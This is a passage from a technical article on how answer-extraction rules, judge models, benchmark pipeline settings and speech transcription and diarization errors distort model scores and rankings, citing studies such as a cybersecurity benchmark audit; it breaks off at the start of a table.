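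Adding examples to a prompt can make a model's answers harder to extract. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the original parser failed on 19.5% of responses when the prompt contained no examples and on 76% when it contained five. With five examples, parsing failures lowered Llama 3.3 70B's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by about 0.53. The real decline in its answers was about half that. Without a better parser, the strongest model in the no-example setting would have ranked last.

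### When the extractor answers the question itself

When xFinder disagreed with the students, it had usually returned a letter where they had found no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built a test set of such cases, MMLU-Adversarial. In 1,000 of its responses, another model had changed the final answer so that it contradicted the reasoning. Another 1,000 contained arguments for several options in turn. Under the students' guidelines, the correct output for all of them was "[No valid answer]".

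| Extractor | Contradictory responses rejected | Responses with several answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The result for contradictory responses is weaker evidence against xFinder than it seems, because Yu and colleagues' definition counts the single answer given after the reasoning. For example, one response argues that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ends with "Answer: B. Africa", so xFinder should return B. However, xFinder also accepted nearly all the responses that settle on several answers, which the definition does not justify.

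In a separate test, the researchers gave xFinder made-up responses that listed all the options and said the correct one was easy to identify, without naming it. On the MMLU-Redux questions, the larger xFinder returned an answer letter for 58.9% of the responses with one wording and 54.0% with another. Between 68% and 70% of those letters were correct. Nothing in the responses pointed to the right option, so xFinder must often have solved the question itself.

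The smaller xFinder seems to have guessed. It returned a letter for 45.7% and 43.2% of the same responses, and only 28–29% of those letters were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When a third wording gave "The correct option is:" followed by the whole list of options, the smaller model returned a letter 96.9% of the time, and 23.1% of those letters were correct.

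An extractor that solves questions gives a model marks for answers the model never gave, and models with the most incoherent responses gain the most. If 12% of a model's responses contained no valid answer (about the rate in the reasoning setting) and the extractor answered all of those questions itself, getting 70% right, the model's score would rise by about eight points. That is close to a worst case, because the made-up responses were designed to provoke the error.

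### Errors after the pattern has found the answer

A correct answer can also be marked wrong after the pattern has found it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured parsing errors and matching errors separately for 36 models on 15 tasks. They asked the models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A parsing error occurs when the pattern finds no such line. A matching error occurs when the pattern finds the line but the comparison with the reference gives the wrong verdict. To decide which responses were correct, the researchers used a large language model as judge, which agreed with human markers on 97.5% of 3,212 responses.

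Parsing failures varied by model family. On questions about a given passage, the pattern failed on under 1% of responses from Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, but on 29–53% of those from the smallest Llama-3 model. Larger models usually kept to the format better, but on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the pattern failed on 92.1% of responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 and 18.5% of those from the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model could follow the instruction, since its failure rate on MMLU was 0.9%.

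The next table shows how many percentage points the pattern-based scores were from the true ones and how each model's rank among the 36 changed on average.

| Model and type of task | Total error | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions on a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
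| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

Gemma-3 27B's score fell by almost 29 points on the passage questions, but it dropped only two places in the ranking because most other models lost a similar amount. Gemma-3 4B rose six places on multiple choice even though its own score was almost accurate, because the extraction patterns had lowered its competitors' scores.

Matching errors are easy to overlook. The share of readable answers would not reveal the problem with Qwen-3 32B on multiple choice, where parsing errors lowered its score by half a point and matching errors lowered it by 23 points. For the same reason, using a second method only when parsing fails helps little. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge responses. On multiple-choice tasks, verdicts based on the patterns were right 88.8% of the time. Using the classifier as a backup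 raised this to 90.5%, and using it on every response raised it to 97.7%.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares pattern-based scores with human judgment. A person marked three other models' responses to 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table lists the pattern-based score first and the human score second.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
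|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 → 89 | 79 → 85 | 80 → 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 → 66 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 → 92 | 59 → 90 | 82 → 93 |
| GPQA | 42 → 50 | 54 → 62 | 46 → 46 |

On MMLU, Gemma leads Qwen by one point when the patterns extract the answers but trails it by five when the human marker does. Llama likewise overtakes Gemma on MMLU-Pro and GPQA when the human marker replaces the patterns. The report attributes the MMLU reversal largely to Gemma following the requested format more closely, while other responses put the answer in bold, italics or a box. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so small leads could be due to chance. But sampling can't explain why a model's score differs between the patterns and the human marker, because both scores come from the same responses. Qwen also leads in the full MMLU results, by 84.0% to 80.4%, which are based on three judge models.

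### Asking the model for its answer again

Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, give an extraction pattern many more chances to go wrong. Jo and colleagues tested five of them on MMLU with their five extraction rules, one of which also required a change to the prompt. Qwen3-8B ranked first under a strict rule, ahead of the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. It fell to third under a broader version of the same rule, which put Qwen3-14B first. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with the strict rule and 68.4% with the broader one.

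The researchers propose a method they call answer regeneration. The program gives the model the original question and the model's own full response, adds "Answer:", and has it answer without further reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, the program then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. This is the same as the first-token method, except that the prompt now includes the model's reasoning.

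On MMLU, regeneration scored each of the five models 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than that model's best pattern rule did. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign of accuracy. That is weak evidence, since a method can produce the expected order for the wrong reasons. Their human check is more convincing, because they labelled 300 responses on which a rule and regeneration disagreed, and regeneration matched the human label far more often than the rule did.

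The researchers also had other models do the regenerating, and the results suggest that the extra call only occasionally solves the question anew, the objection also raised against xFinder. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters read Qwen3-32B's responses, the score was 86.3%, against 87.1% when Qwen3-32B read its own. Such a small model could hardly have solved that many questions itself. But R1-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five, scored 68.8% when it read its own responses and 72.1% when Qwen3-32B read them, so a strong model may sometimes substitute its own answer.

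Regeneration also returns an answer when the model ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, which happened in 3–7% of responses. The denominator rule should determine whether the model's best guess earns credit in these cases, but with regeneration the guess is scored even if no one has made that decision. When regeneration and a pattern rule disagreed on GSM8K, regeneration was right in 16.3% of cases and the pattern rule in 6.1%, so neither was right in most of them.

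Judge models were unreliable in this study. Jo and colleagues had several of them mark Qwen3-32B's answers to TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and the scores ranged from 0% to 93.9%. In a sample of 100 answers, one judge rejected 43 of the 51 that a person accepted. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found judges of similar size far more reliable on other tasks with a shorter prompt, so the instructions may be part of the problem.

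### When losing marks for format is fair

Many of these losses are arguably deserved. If a model doesn't end with "Final answer: C" when the prompt requires it, it has failed to follow an instruction, and a user may care about that.

The objection is strongest when another program will use the output. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), models had to return findings from research papers under the key "answers", and many used another key, such as "result". A program that looks for "answers" would get nothing from those outputs, so anyone choosing a model for that job should count the failure. But format compliance in this study was unrelated to the quality of the extracted evidence. A combined score would have hidden how models did on each, so the study repaired the malformed outputs before scoring them and reported compliance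 separately.

It is unfair for a model to lose points this way if the prompt never asked for a format, as in Molfese and colleagues' free setting, or if the extractor is stricter than the instruction. For example, an extractor may reject the requested phrase because it is in bold, though a reasonable reader would accept it. Yu and colleagues also object to marking a model wrong for its format when the test is meant to measure knowledge and reasoning, and *EuroLLM-22B* argues that minor formatting differences should count only in tests of instruction-following, such as IFEval. For Llama-3 70B, the pattern failed on 0.9% of MMLU responses and 92.1% of MATH responses, so a MATH score that includes those failures is a poor measure of both mathematical ability and instruction-following.

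Enforcing the format more strictly can reduce the ability the test is supposed to measure. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply only with "Final answer:" and the answer, the average GSM8K score was 43.1%, because the models had no room to reason. Letting them reason before that line raised the average to 73.6%, the same as with no format instruction.

Leniency can also be unfair if only some models benefit. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) asked models to put their answers in a box. Until October 2026, its leaderboardrules were to read the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise search the text for a letter. A model that boxed its answers on 95% of exam questions was therefore graded almost entirely under the stricter box rule, and it ranked two places below a model that boxed its answers on 6%. The benchmark now reads only boxed answers for every model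 and reports the share of readable answers alongside accuracy.

Reading the same responses with both a strict and a lenient parser, each applied to every model, separates the ability to answer correctly from the ability to follow the format. If the two scores are nearly equal, the choice of parser has little effect on the result. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses this method to study whether models decline to answer when no option is right. Its main results come from a parser that tolerates small variations in wording, and it uses a strict parser to measure adherence to the format. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long models can carry out a task without mistakes, counts format failures separately and finds that they explain only a small part of the errors.

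## Audits of whole benchmark pipelines

An extraction study starts from responses that a model has already written, so it can't show whether an earlier step stopped the model from answering. In September 2026 Berriche and colleagues published an audit of every step, from the questions to the final average, in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose open-weight models, and four models specialised for security. They checked each benchmark for 15 kinds of fault, which they call failure modes. Of the 120 possible pairings of benchmark and fault, they found 34, with at least two kinds of fault in every benchmark.

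Even reconstructing the pipelines was hard. The researchers examined nine settings per benchmark, including the prompt, the length limit, the extraction rule and the denominator rule. The documentation omitted 36 of the 72 settings and was inconsistent with the released files on eight more. Two teams could therefore follow the same paper and run different tests. For example, the CyberMetric benchmark's paper specifies that the model should choose its words with some randomness, but the released script in effect always takes the most likely next token. With the script's setting, the security model Primus-Merged tended to continue the instructions instead of answering, and scored 17.2%. With the paper's setting, it scored 57.2%.

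### What re-scoring and new responses can prove

Re-scoring isolates the effect of one rule, and anyone with the same stored responses can reproduce the result. But it can't recover an answer that the model never gave. Getting one requires running the model again under different settings, which Berriche and colleagues call re-generation. Re-generation can prove that a model was able to answer, but it is weaker evidence about what went wrong, because several settings may change at once.

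Re-scoring cannot help when a response contains no answer to extract. This happened often with CyberMetric, whose prompt specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X itself on 404 of 500 questions, and the security model Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490. After the researchers reworded the instruction and standardised the other settings, Gemma-4's score rose from 4.0% to 95.2% and Foundation-Sec's from 1.0% to 85.2%.

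Of the settings that control how a model generates its response, the stop sequence had the largest effect. A stop sequence is text that ends the response as soon as the model produces it. RedSage-Bench used a line break, which is reasonable if the response is a single letter. But Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so a line break in the reasoning ended every response before the answer. The model scored 0.0% with the stop sequence and 85.9% without it.

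The stop sequence may not account for all 85.9 points, because the repaired run also raised the length limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, according to the audit's record of settings. Qwen3.6 might have used up 100 tokens before it reached an answer, so removing the stop sequence alone could have raised the score much less.

### Different rules for the same responses

The researchers found other faults by applying two extraction rules to the same stored responses. One task asks for a CVSS vector, a short code that describes how severe a software vulnerability is. CTI-Bench, a benchmark on cyber threats, tells models to put the vector on the last line, but its extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the response. The extractor of a similar benchmark, AthenaBench, reads only the last line.

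The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a vector. The rate across all 10,000 responses was lower, at 21.7%, because in many of them neither rule found a vector. Disagreement varied widely by model, from zero for GPT-5.4 to 44.4% for Llama-3.3 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In one Primus-Merged response, unrelated text follows the correct vector, so the last-line rule finds nothing.

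RedSage-Bench reports several scores for each response but does not specify which is the main one. Exact match requires the response to be the right letter and nothing else, while prefix match only requires it to begin with that letter. The two scores differ by less than one point for five of the ten models, but by 24 to 80 points for four others. One of those four is RedSage-Qwen3, which comes from the same team as the benchmark. It ranks seventh under exact match, with 10.8%, and joint fourth under prefix match, with 86.0%.

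Attacker attribution, which means identifying the hacking group behind an attack, also requires entity resolution because one group can have several names, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear. Under CTI-Bench's strict score, an answer is correct only if it matches the name in the answer key, so the right group can be marked wrong under another name. Under the lenient score, other names for the group are also correct, but so are groups that are merely related. When Llama-3.3 answered "Transparent Tribe" and the key had "SideCopy", a related group, the answer was wrong under the strict score and right under the lenient one.

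Llama-3.3 scored 70% on CTI-Bench under lenient grading and 0% on AthenaBench, which gives no credit for related groups. This is the audit's largest attribution gap, but the two benchmarks use different questions, so the grading rule may explain only part of it. Grading the same CTI-Bench responses leniently raised scores by 6 to 30 points but didn't change the order of the top five models. Qwen3.6 gained the most but still finished one answer behind the model above it.

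### Two right answers out of 1,000

In one CTI-Bench task, models match a vulnerability to its underlying type of weakness. The released scoring leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator, which produced the most extreme score in the audit. Gemma-4 ranked first with 100% because only two of its 1,000 answers were readable and both were right. Many of the others were repeated digits or similar nonsense.

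The table shows this case and four others. The last column gives the score from the audit's standardised pipeline, in which the models answered again with better prompts and settings.

| Model and task | Unreadable answers left out | Unreadable answers counted as wrong | Standardised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, matching weaknesses | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, questions on weaknesses | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
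| Foundation-Sec, true or false | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.3, multiple choice | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4, multiple choice | 52.9% | 12.9% | 74.4% |

The audit lists 19 cases in which leaving out unreadable answers and counting them as wrong give scores more than five points apart. In all 19, leaving them out gave the score closer to the standardised one, although counting them as wrong is usually considered the cautious choice. This suggests that most of the unreadable answers came from faulty prompts or extractors, not from questions that the models couldn't answer.

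Leaving out responses that contain no answer is still not a good rule. A score based on two answers is mostly luck, and the rule rewards models for declining hard questions. Gemma-4 ranks first on the weakness-matching task under one rule and last under the other, but fifth in the standardised pipeline. Neither rule could have produced that fifth-place rank, because the stored responses contained almost no answers.

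### How the rankings changed

Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through the standardised pipeline to compare rankings. The pipeline gives each response enough room, counts unreadable answers as wrong, and uses a judge instead of the benchmarks' own extractors. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks.

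The next table gives the Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers also separated the effect of new responses from the effect of extraction. They measured the first by using the same text pattern to extract answers from the old and new responses, and the second by extracting answers from the new responses twice, once with the pattern and once with the judge.

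| Benchmark | Original and standardised rankings | New responses only | New extraction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On five of the eight benchmarks, the new responses changed the order more than the new extraction did. Many of the lost answers were therefore missing before any extractor ran, so storing the responses would not have recovered them.

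The ranking change on MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, would matter to anyone choosing a model for security work. Specialised models took the top three places in the original ranking, but none of the four specialised models made the top five in the standardised ranking. Primus-Nemotron fell from first to eighth. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of the smaller moves. But when the researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, every move of three or more places, on any benchmark, kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws.

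The published rank changes also don't reflect two of the worst faults. For RedSage-Bench, the "original" ranking already uses Qwen3.6's score without the stop sequence, so Qwen3.6 rises by one place. It would have risen by seven from its score with the stop sequence, 0.0%. GPT-5.4 is the only model that never moved three places, but its published rank changes are consistent only with a repaired score on SecEval, where the released settings had caused the program to grade error messages.

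### Whether the standardised ranking is right

In the standardised pipeline, GPT-5.4 extracts the answer from each response and grades it, and it is also one of the models being ranked. Berriche and colleagues checked whether this distorted the results. People agreed with all 80 verdicts in a random sample. GPT-5.4 was right in 113 of 120 difficult cases, such as those where it disagreed with a text pattern.

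Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded nearly all the stored responses from the other nine models. Its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's in 99.6% of cases, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. GPT-5.4 scored its own responses 0.22 points higher than Sonnet scored them, which is far too little to explain moves of five or seven places.

A judge is not always more accurate than matching text patterns, however. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a study of whether models can tell when their own answers are right, first used a judge to grade answers to its multiple-choice questions. A human check showed that the judge accepted too many wrong answers, so the study switched to text patterns.

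Other choices in the audit have no single correct answer. For example, the standardised pipeline gives no credit for naming a related hacking group, though partial credit would be reasonable. It also scores written answers rather than first-token probabilities, and this choice determines which of two models scores higher on RedSage-Bench. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% on probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%.

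The "original" scores are also partly reconstructions. SECURE was released without an extractor, so the researchers wrote one that takes the first option letter in the response. Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before answering, so the extractor recorded A regardless of the model's actual choice. The model's low original score may therefore reflect the reconstruction more than the benchmark.

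The standardised pipeline does not correct the answer keys either. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same "wrong" answer. A model with web search checked 998 of these questions and marked the key as wrong in 238. These were the most suspicious questions, so the overall share of wrong keys is probably much lower.

The researchers call the pipeline a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator, which seems right. It gives strong evidence that the original rankings depended on settings unrelated to security knowledge, and that Gemma-4 was much better than its original scores suggested. It gives weaker evidence about how models with similar scores rank. On SecBench, the top three models scored 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, each with a margin of error of more than two points either way.

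### A repair that barely changed the ranking

Repairing an extractor can also leave a ranking almost unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 existing benchmarks, and tests 15 models on it in English and Korean. The prompt asked models to put the final answer in a box. The original scoring counted an answer as wrong if the extractor couldn't find it, which happened with 97.99% of the Korean responses from Gemma-3-4B, a small model, compared with 13.33% of its English responses.

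The researchers then improved the Korean extractor and re-scored the stored responses. The failure rate fell to 1.14% for Gemma-3-4B and from 66.77% to 14.81% for OLMo-3-7B, another small model. However, another table in the paper lists Gemma-3-4B's remaining failures at 43.40%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99.

That correlation can hide changes that matter to some users. With 15 models, it results when one model climbs two places and two others each drop one. The repair could change a decision about whether to use Gemma-3-4B, but it changed almost nothing for somebody choosing among the leading models.

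BenchHub's failures were as severe as some in the audit, but only a few of its 15 models had high failure rates, and the two worst affected were weak anyway. On Korean knowledge questions, those two score 17% and 20% in the paper and the next model scores 41%, so either could gain 20 points and still rank below the other 13. In the audit, the failures also affected strong models. Gemma-4 was ninth on SecEval with 9.5% and second in the standardised ranking with 78.3%, and its rise pushed seven other models down.

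The effect of extraction errors on rankings also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. On MMLU-CS, all ten standardised scores lie between 74% and 90%, so a model that loses a tenth of its answers can fall most of the way down the ranking. On AthenaBench, the scores range from about 51% to 75%, and changing only the extraction left the order almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99, as in BenchHub.

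After repairing BenchHub's extractor, the researchers read 160 responses that it still couldn't parse. Only two contained a valid answer. The rest gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or never answered. Counting such responses as wrong is easy to defend once someone has read a sample.

### What common scripts do with unreadable answers

To judge how unevenly failures fall across models, readers need to know how many of each model's answers were unreadable. Some scripts conceal that number. MMLU-Pro is a widely used benchmark with over 12,000 questions, each with up to ten options, A to J. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, describes the benchmark's evaluation code. The code first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both searches fail, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the response.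 If there is none, it picks a letter at random.

The random guess has little effect on the score, because it is right one time in ten. If a model is right 60% of the time and the code can't read a fifth of its responses, whether right or wrong, guessing raises its score only from 48% to about 50%. But guessing also gives every unread response a letter, so unless somebody has logged the guesses, the results look as though the code had read every response.

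The step before the random guess can do more harm, because "I" is both an option and an English word. If a model writes "I cannot determine the answer", the code can record this refusal as option I, without making a random guess.

Scores labelled "MMLU-Pro" may also come from different code. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small language models, uses a custom parser. The prompt asks for "The answer is (X)", but the parser first looks for a letter at the start of one of the last five lines. A model that repeats an option near the end of its response could be marked on that letter instead of its stated answer. *ABCD* uses a third method, which compares the model's wording with the text of the options if the first two patterns fail, and guesses only when the model gives no answer.

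*Artifacts or Abduction* gave each invalid answer a fixed 0.25 points, which avoids random draws. Counting those answers as wrong instead did not change the study's conclusions.

Other scripts give no credit for answers they can't read and report how many there were. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, first accepted only a letter inside a specified tag. It added looser rules, such as accepting a letter without the tag, after a review of the responses. It calculates scores with and without the looser rules and shows what share of each model's responses each rule matched.

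*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* also counts unreadable answers as wrong and reports that they made up 1.5% of all 345,600 responses and at most 4.2% of any one model's responses. Unreadable answers alone therefore can't explain one model's lead over another if it is more than 4.2 points.

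## Transcription and speaker labels

A pipeline that starts from recordings has to transcribe them first, and it can get the words wrong or attribute them to the wrong speaker. A benchmark script doesn't need this step because it starts from text that a model wrote.

As in the podcast project, a recogniser converts the sound into words, diarization separates the voices, and a third step names the speakers. This step may compare each voice with a voiceprint, a stored numerical summary of how a known person sounds.

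*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) explains that the order of transcription and speaker division affects the errors. Some systems do the two separately and then match the results by time, which causes errors where the timelines disagree. Others divide the speakers first and transcribe each stretch of speech on its own, which can cut off words at the boundaries.

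### Word error rate

Word error rate compares a transcript with a reference, usually one made by a person:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Added words can push the rate above 100%. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, found a recording on which Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, repeated itself so often that the rate passed 2,000%.

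Word error rate counts every word equally, however much it matters. If a speech recogniser turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding", it reverses what the patient said, but in a consultation of 1,000 words this single error adds only 0.1 percentage points to the word error rate.

The example comes from *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well word error rate tracks clinical harm. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with their machine transcripts and judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate distinguished harmful errors from harmless ones only weakly. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The test was hard because the utterances averaged 11 words and the researchers had removed the perfect transcripts. Word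 error rate might track harm more closely over whole consultations.

Names have the same problem. *AI Engineer transcription, timing, and diarization*, a comparison of recognisers on conference talks, includes a talk with 26 mentions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Parakeet v3 wrote "Cloud" for 19 of them, although its transcript differed from the reference on only 3.92% of words. Whisper differed on more words (4.29%) but made this mistake only six times, so its transcript would have been better for counting mentions of Claude. The reference was itself a machine transcript, so these percentages measure disagreement rather than error.

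The choice of reference transcript can also change which speech recogniser scores best. When a person who stutters says a word three times but intends to say it once, a transcriber could reasonably write it once or three times. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026), a study of atypical speech, found that one recogniser ranked first when scored against the intended words and a different one ranked first when scored against the words as spoken.

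### From faulty transcripts to faulty summaries

Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025), in *Afrispeech-Dialog*, measured how transcription errors affect summaries. They recorded 50 simulated conversations in African-accented English. Nine language models summarised each medical conversation twice, once from a human transcript and once from Whisper's. Another model then scored how well each summary preserved the details of the human transcript. Sanni and colleagues report that summaries made from Whisper's transcripts scored 2 to 5 points lower on average.

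The models' individual results varied more widely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.1 points, while Phi-3-mini gained 2.9. Gemma-2-9b came third with the human transcripts and first with Whisper's, because its score hardly changed while those of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o fell. The dataset has only 20 medical conversations, so chance could explain this change in ranking. Language models can also make up for some errors in what they read, as *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes in a review of two competitions in transcribing conversations.

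A pipeline that ranks speakers faces a different risk, since the recogniser may transcribe some of them more accurately than others. Whisper's word error rate was 20.4% on the African-accented conversations, against 16.0% on a standard set of meetings and 11.3% on a set of company earnings calls. The recordings differ in more than accent, so accent may explain only part of the gap. But an extractor that works from these transcripts will probably miss more of what the less accurately transcribed speakers said.

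### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes invent text. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found invented passages in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). About 38% of those passages were potentially harmful or misleading. Invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses, so the problem does not affect all speakers equally.

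Later studies used audio without any speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips in a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, which the same paper cites. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), the same model's rate ranged from 63% to 95%, depending on the collection of sounds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, on files that contained only noise, and each produced text for 25% to 29% of them.

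Much of this text would do little damage to a ranking of forecasters, because it often consists of repeated acknowledgements, subtitle phrases or applause markers, which a prediction extractor would probably ignore. A fluent invented sentence is more dangerous because the extractor can't check it against the audio.

The flaw can also spread to newer recognisers, because developers have trained some of them on transcripts that Whisper produced. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists Distil-Whisper and versions of NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet as examples. Two recognisers may therefore make the same mistake because one was trained on the other's output.

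### Ranking spoken output by its transcript

Some benchmarks rank programs that produce speech by transcribing their output with a speech recogniser and counting the word errors. The recogniser's own mistakes also count as errors, so a poor choice of recogniser can reverse the ranking.

De Oliveira and colleagues compared five programs that remove noise from recordings. Twenty listeners wrote down what they heard, and the researchers measured word accuracy (one minus the word error rate). The listeners scored 85.6% on the noisy originals and between 69.0% and 81.2% on the cleaned versions, so all five programs made the speech harder to understand. QuartzNet, a small older recogniser, scored 58.2% on the originals and between 59.7% and 72.7% on the cleaned versions, so a benchmark based on it would have made all five programs look helpful. Whisper and Parakeet, like the listeners, were less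 accurate on the cleaned versions.

Small scoring choices also mattered for the older recognisers. QuartzNet and wav2vec2 don't write punctuation, so leaving it in the reference adds errors to every transcript. Across repeated random resamples of the recordings, leaving punctuation in changed the programs' ranking in 18.6% of samples for QuartzNet and 16.6% for wav2vec2. Using a machine transcript as the reference had a similar effect.

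Rankings are steadier when both recognisers are strong. *Read My Lips* (2026), a study of restoring damaged speech using video, scored the same outputs with Whisper and then with Parakeet. All 15 methods kept the same rank on noisy speech, though only ten had scores that depended on the recogniser. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) also replaced the recognisers in a test of speech translation, which shifted the scores but did not change the main conclusions.

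A transcript also leaves out how the speech sounded. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared judgments of spoken dialogue made from annotated transcripts with judgments made from audio. The two produced broadly the same rankings but differed on tone of voice and background sound.

### Diarization error rate

Diarization has its own error measure, which counts time instead of words:

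diarization error rate = (missed speech + false alarm + speaker confusion) / total speaking time

Missed speech is time when someone talks and the system registers nobody. False alarm is time when the system registers a speaker who isn't talking. Speaker confusion is time that the system assigns to the wrong person. When two people talk at once, the total includes both people's speaking time.

Vispute and colleagues measured all three on 129 office meetings, in which about 30% of the speech overlaps. The table gives each as a percentage of speaking time for five of the systems they tested.

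| System | Missed speech | False alarm | Confusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiariZen md-v2 | 10.99 | 1.65 | 5.68 | 18.32 |
| PyannoteAI Precision-2 | 14.97 | 0.84 | 9.55 | 25.36 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 38.33 | 0.28 | 4.01 | 42.62 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize | 30.66 | 0.47 | 11.96 | 43.09 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 38.66 | 0.22 | 5.25 | 44.13 |

PyannoteAI has a much lower total error than AssemblyAI, but it attributed more than twice as much speech to the wrong person. For a pipeline that credits statements to people, this confusion is more worrying than the total error because it produces misattributed items.

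The missed speech is also partly an artefact. AssemblyAI and ElevenLabs attach a speaker to each word, so the silence between words and the second voice in overlapping speech both count as missed. Vispute and colleagues joined words by the same speaker if the gap was at most a quarter of a second. Allowing gaps of up to three seconds would have cut ElevenLabs' total from 44.1% to 37.4% with the same words and speaker labels.

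The cpWER metric reflects errors in both words and speaker labels. It pools each speaker's words within a recording, matches the anonymous labels to the real speakers in whichever way gives the fewest errors, and then calculates the word error rate. On recordings of dinner parties, PyannoteAI scored 56.4% and SE-DiCoW, an open research system, scored 56.9%. Most of PyannoteAI's errors were omissions. Wrong or added words made up only 17.0 points of its score, compared with 35.2 points for SE-DiCoW. Some of these are words that someone did say, but that the system assigned to the wrong speaker, so two systems with nearly the same score can have very different risks of misattribution.

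Miscounting the speakers is especially damaging because every later step depends on the count. In one competition reviewed in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, the STCON team's system ranked second when the organisers supplied the correct speaker divisions. It did much worse with its own diarization because it found too many speakers in interviews between two people. Among the leading teams, which usually got the count right, diarization error poorly predicted the quality of the final transcript on the two hardest sets of recordings.

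Speaker labels can also be less stable than words. *AI Engineer transcription, timing, and diarization* compared two runs of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 on the same 1,041 talks. The runs disagreed on about 1% of the words. They assigned different speakers to 8% of the matching words and found different numbers of speakers in 409 talks. The runs used different settings, so this isn't a pure test of repeatability.

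### Keeping one identity across recordings

To rank podcast hosts, the pipeline has to recognise the same person across episodes as well as label speakers correctly within each one. The same host may be "speaker 0" in one episode and "speaker 2" in the next. cpWER can't test whether the pipeline links these labels, because it matches labels to people separately for each recording.

Vispute and colleagues therefore also scored the systems with a single pairing for the whole collection. Twelve people took part in the 129 meetings, many of them repeatedly. The table shows both error rates for five commercial systems and the researchers' own system, ThyVoice.

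| System | Labels paired anew for each meeting | One identity across all meetings | Identities found (true number: 12) |
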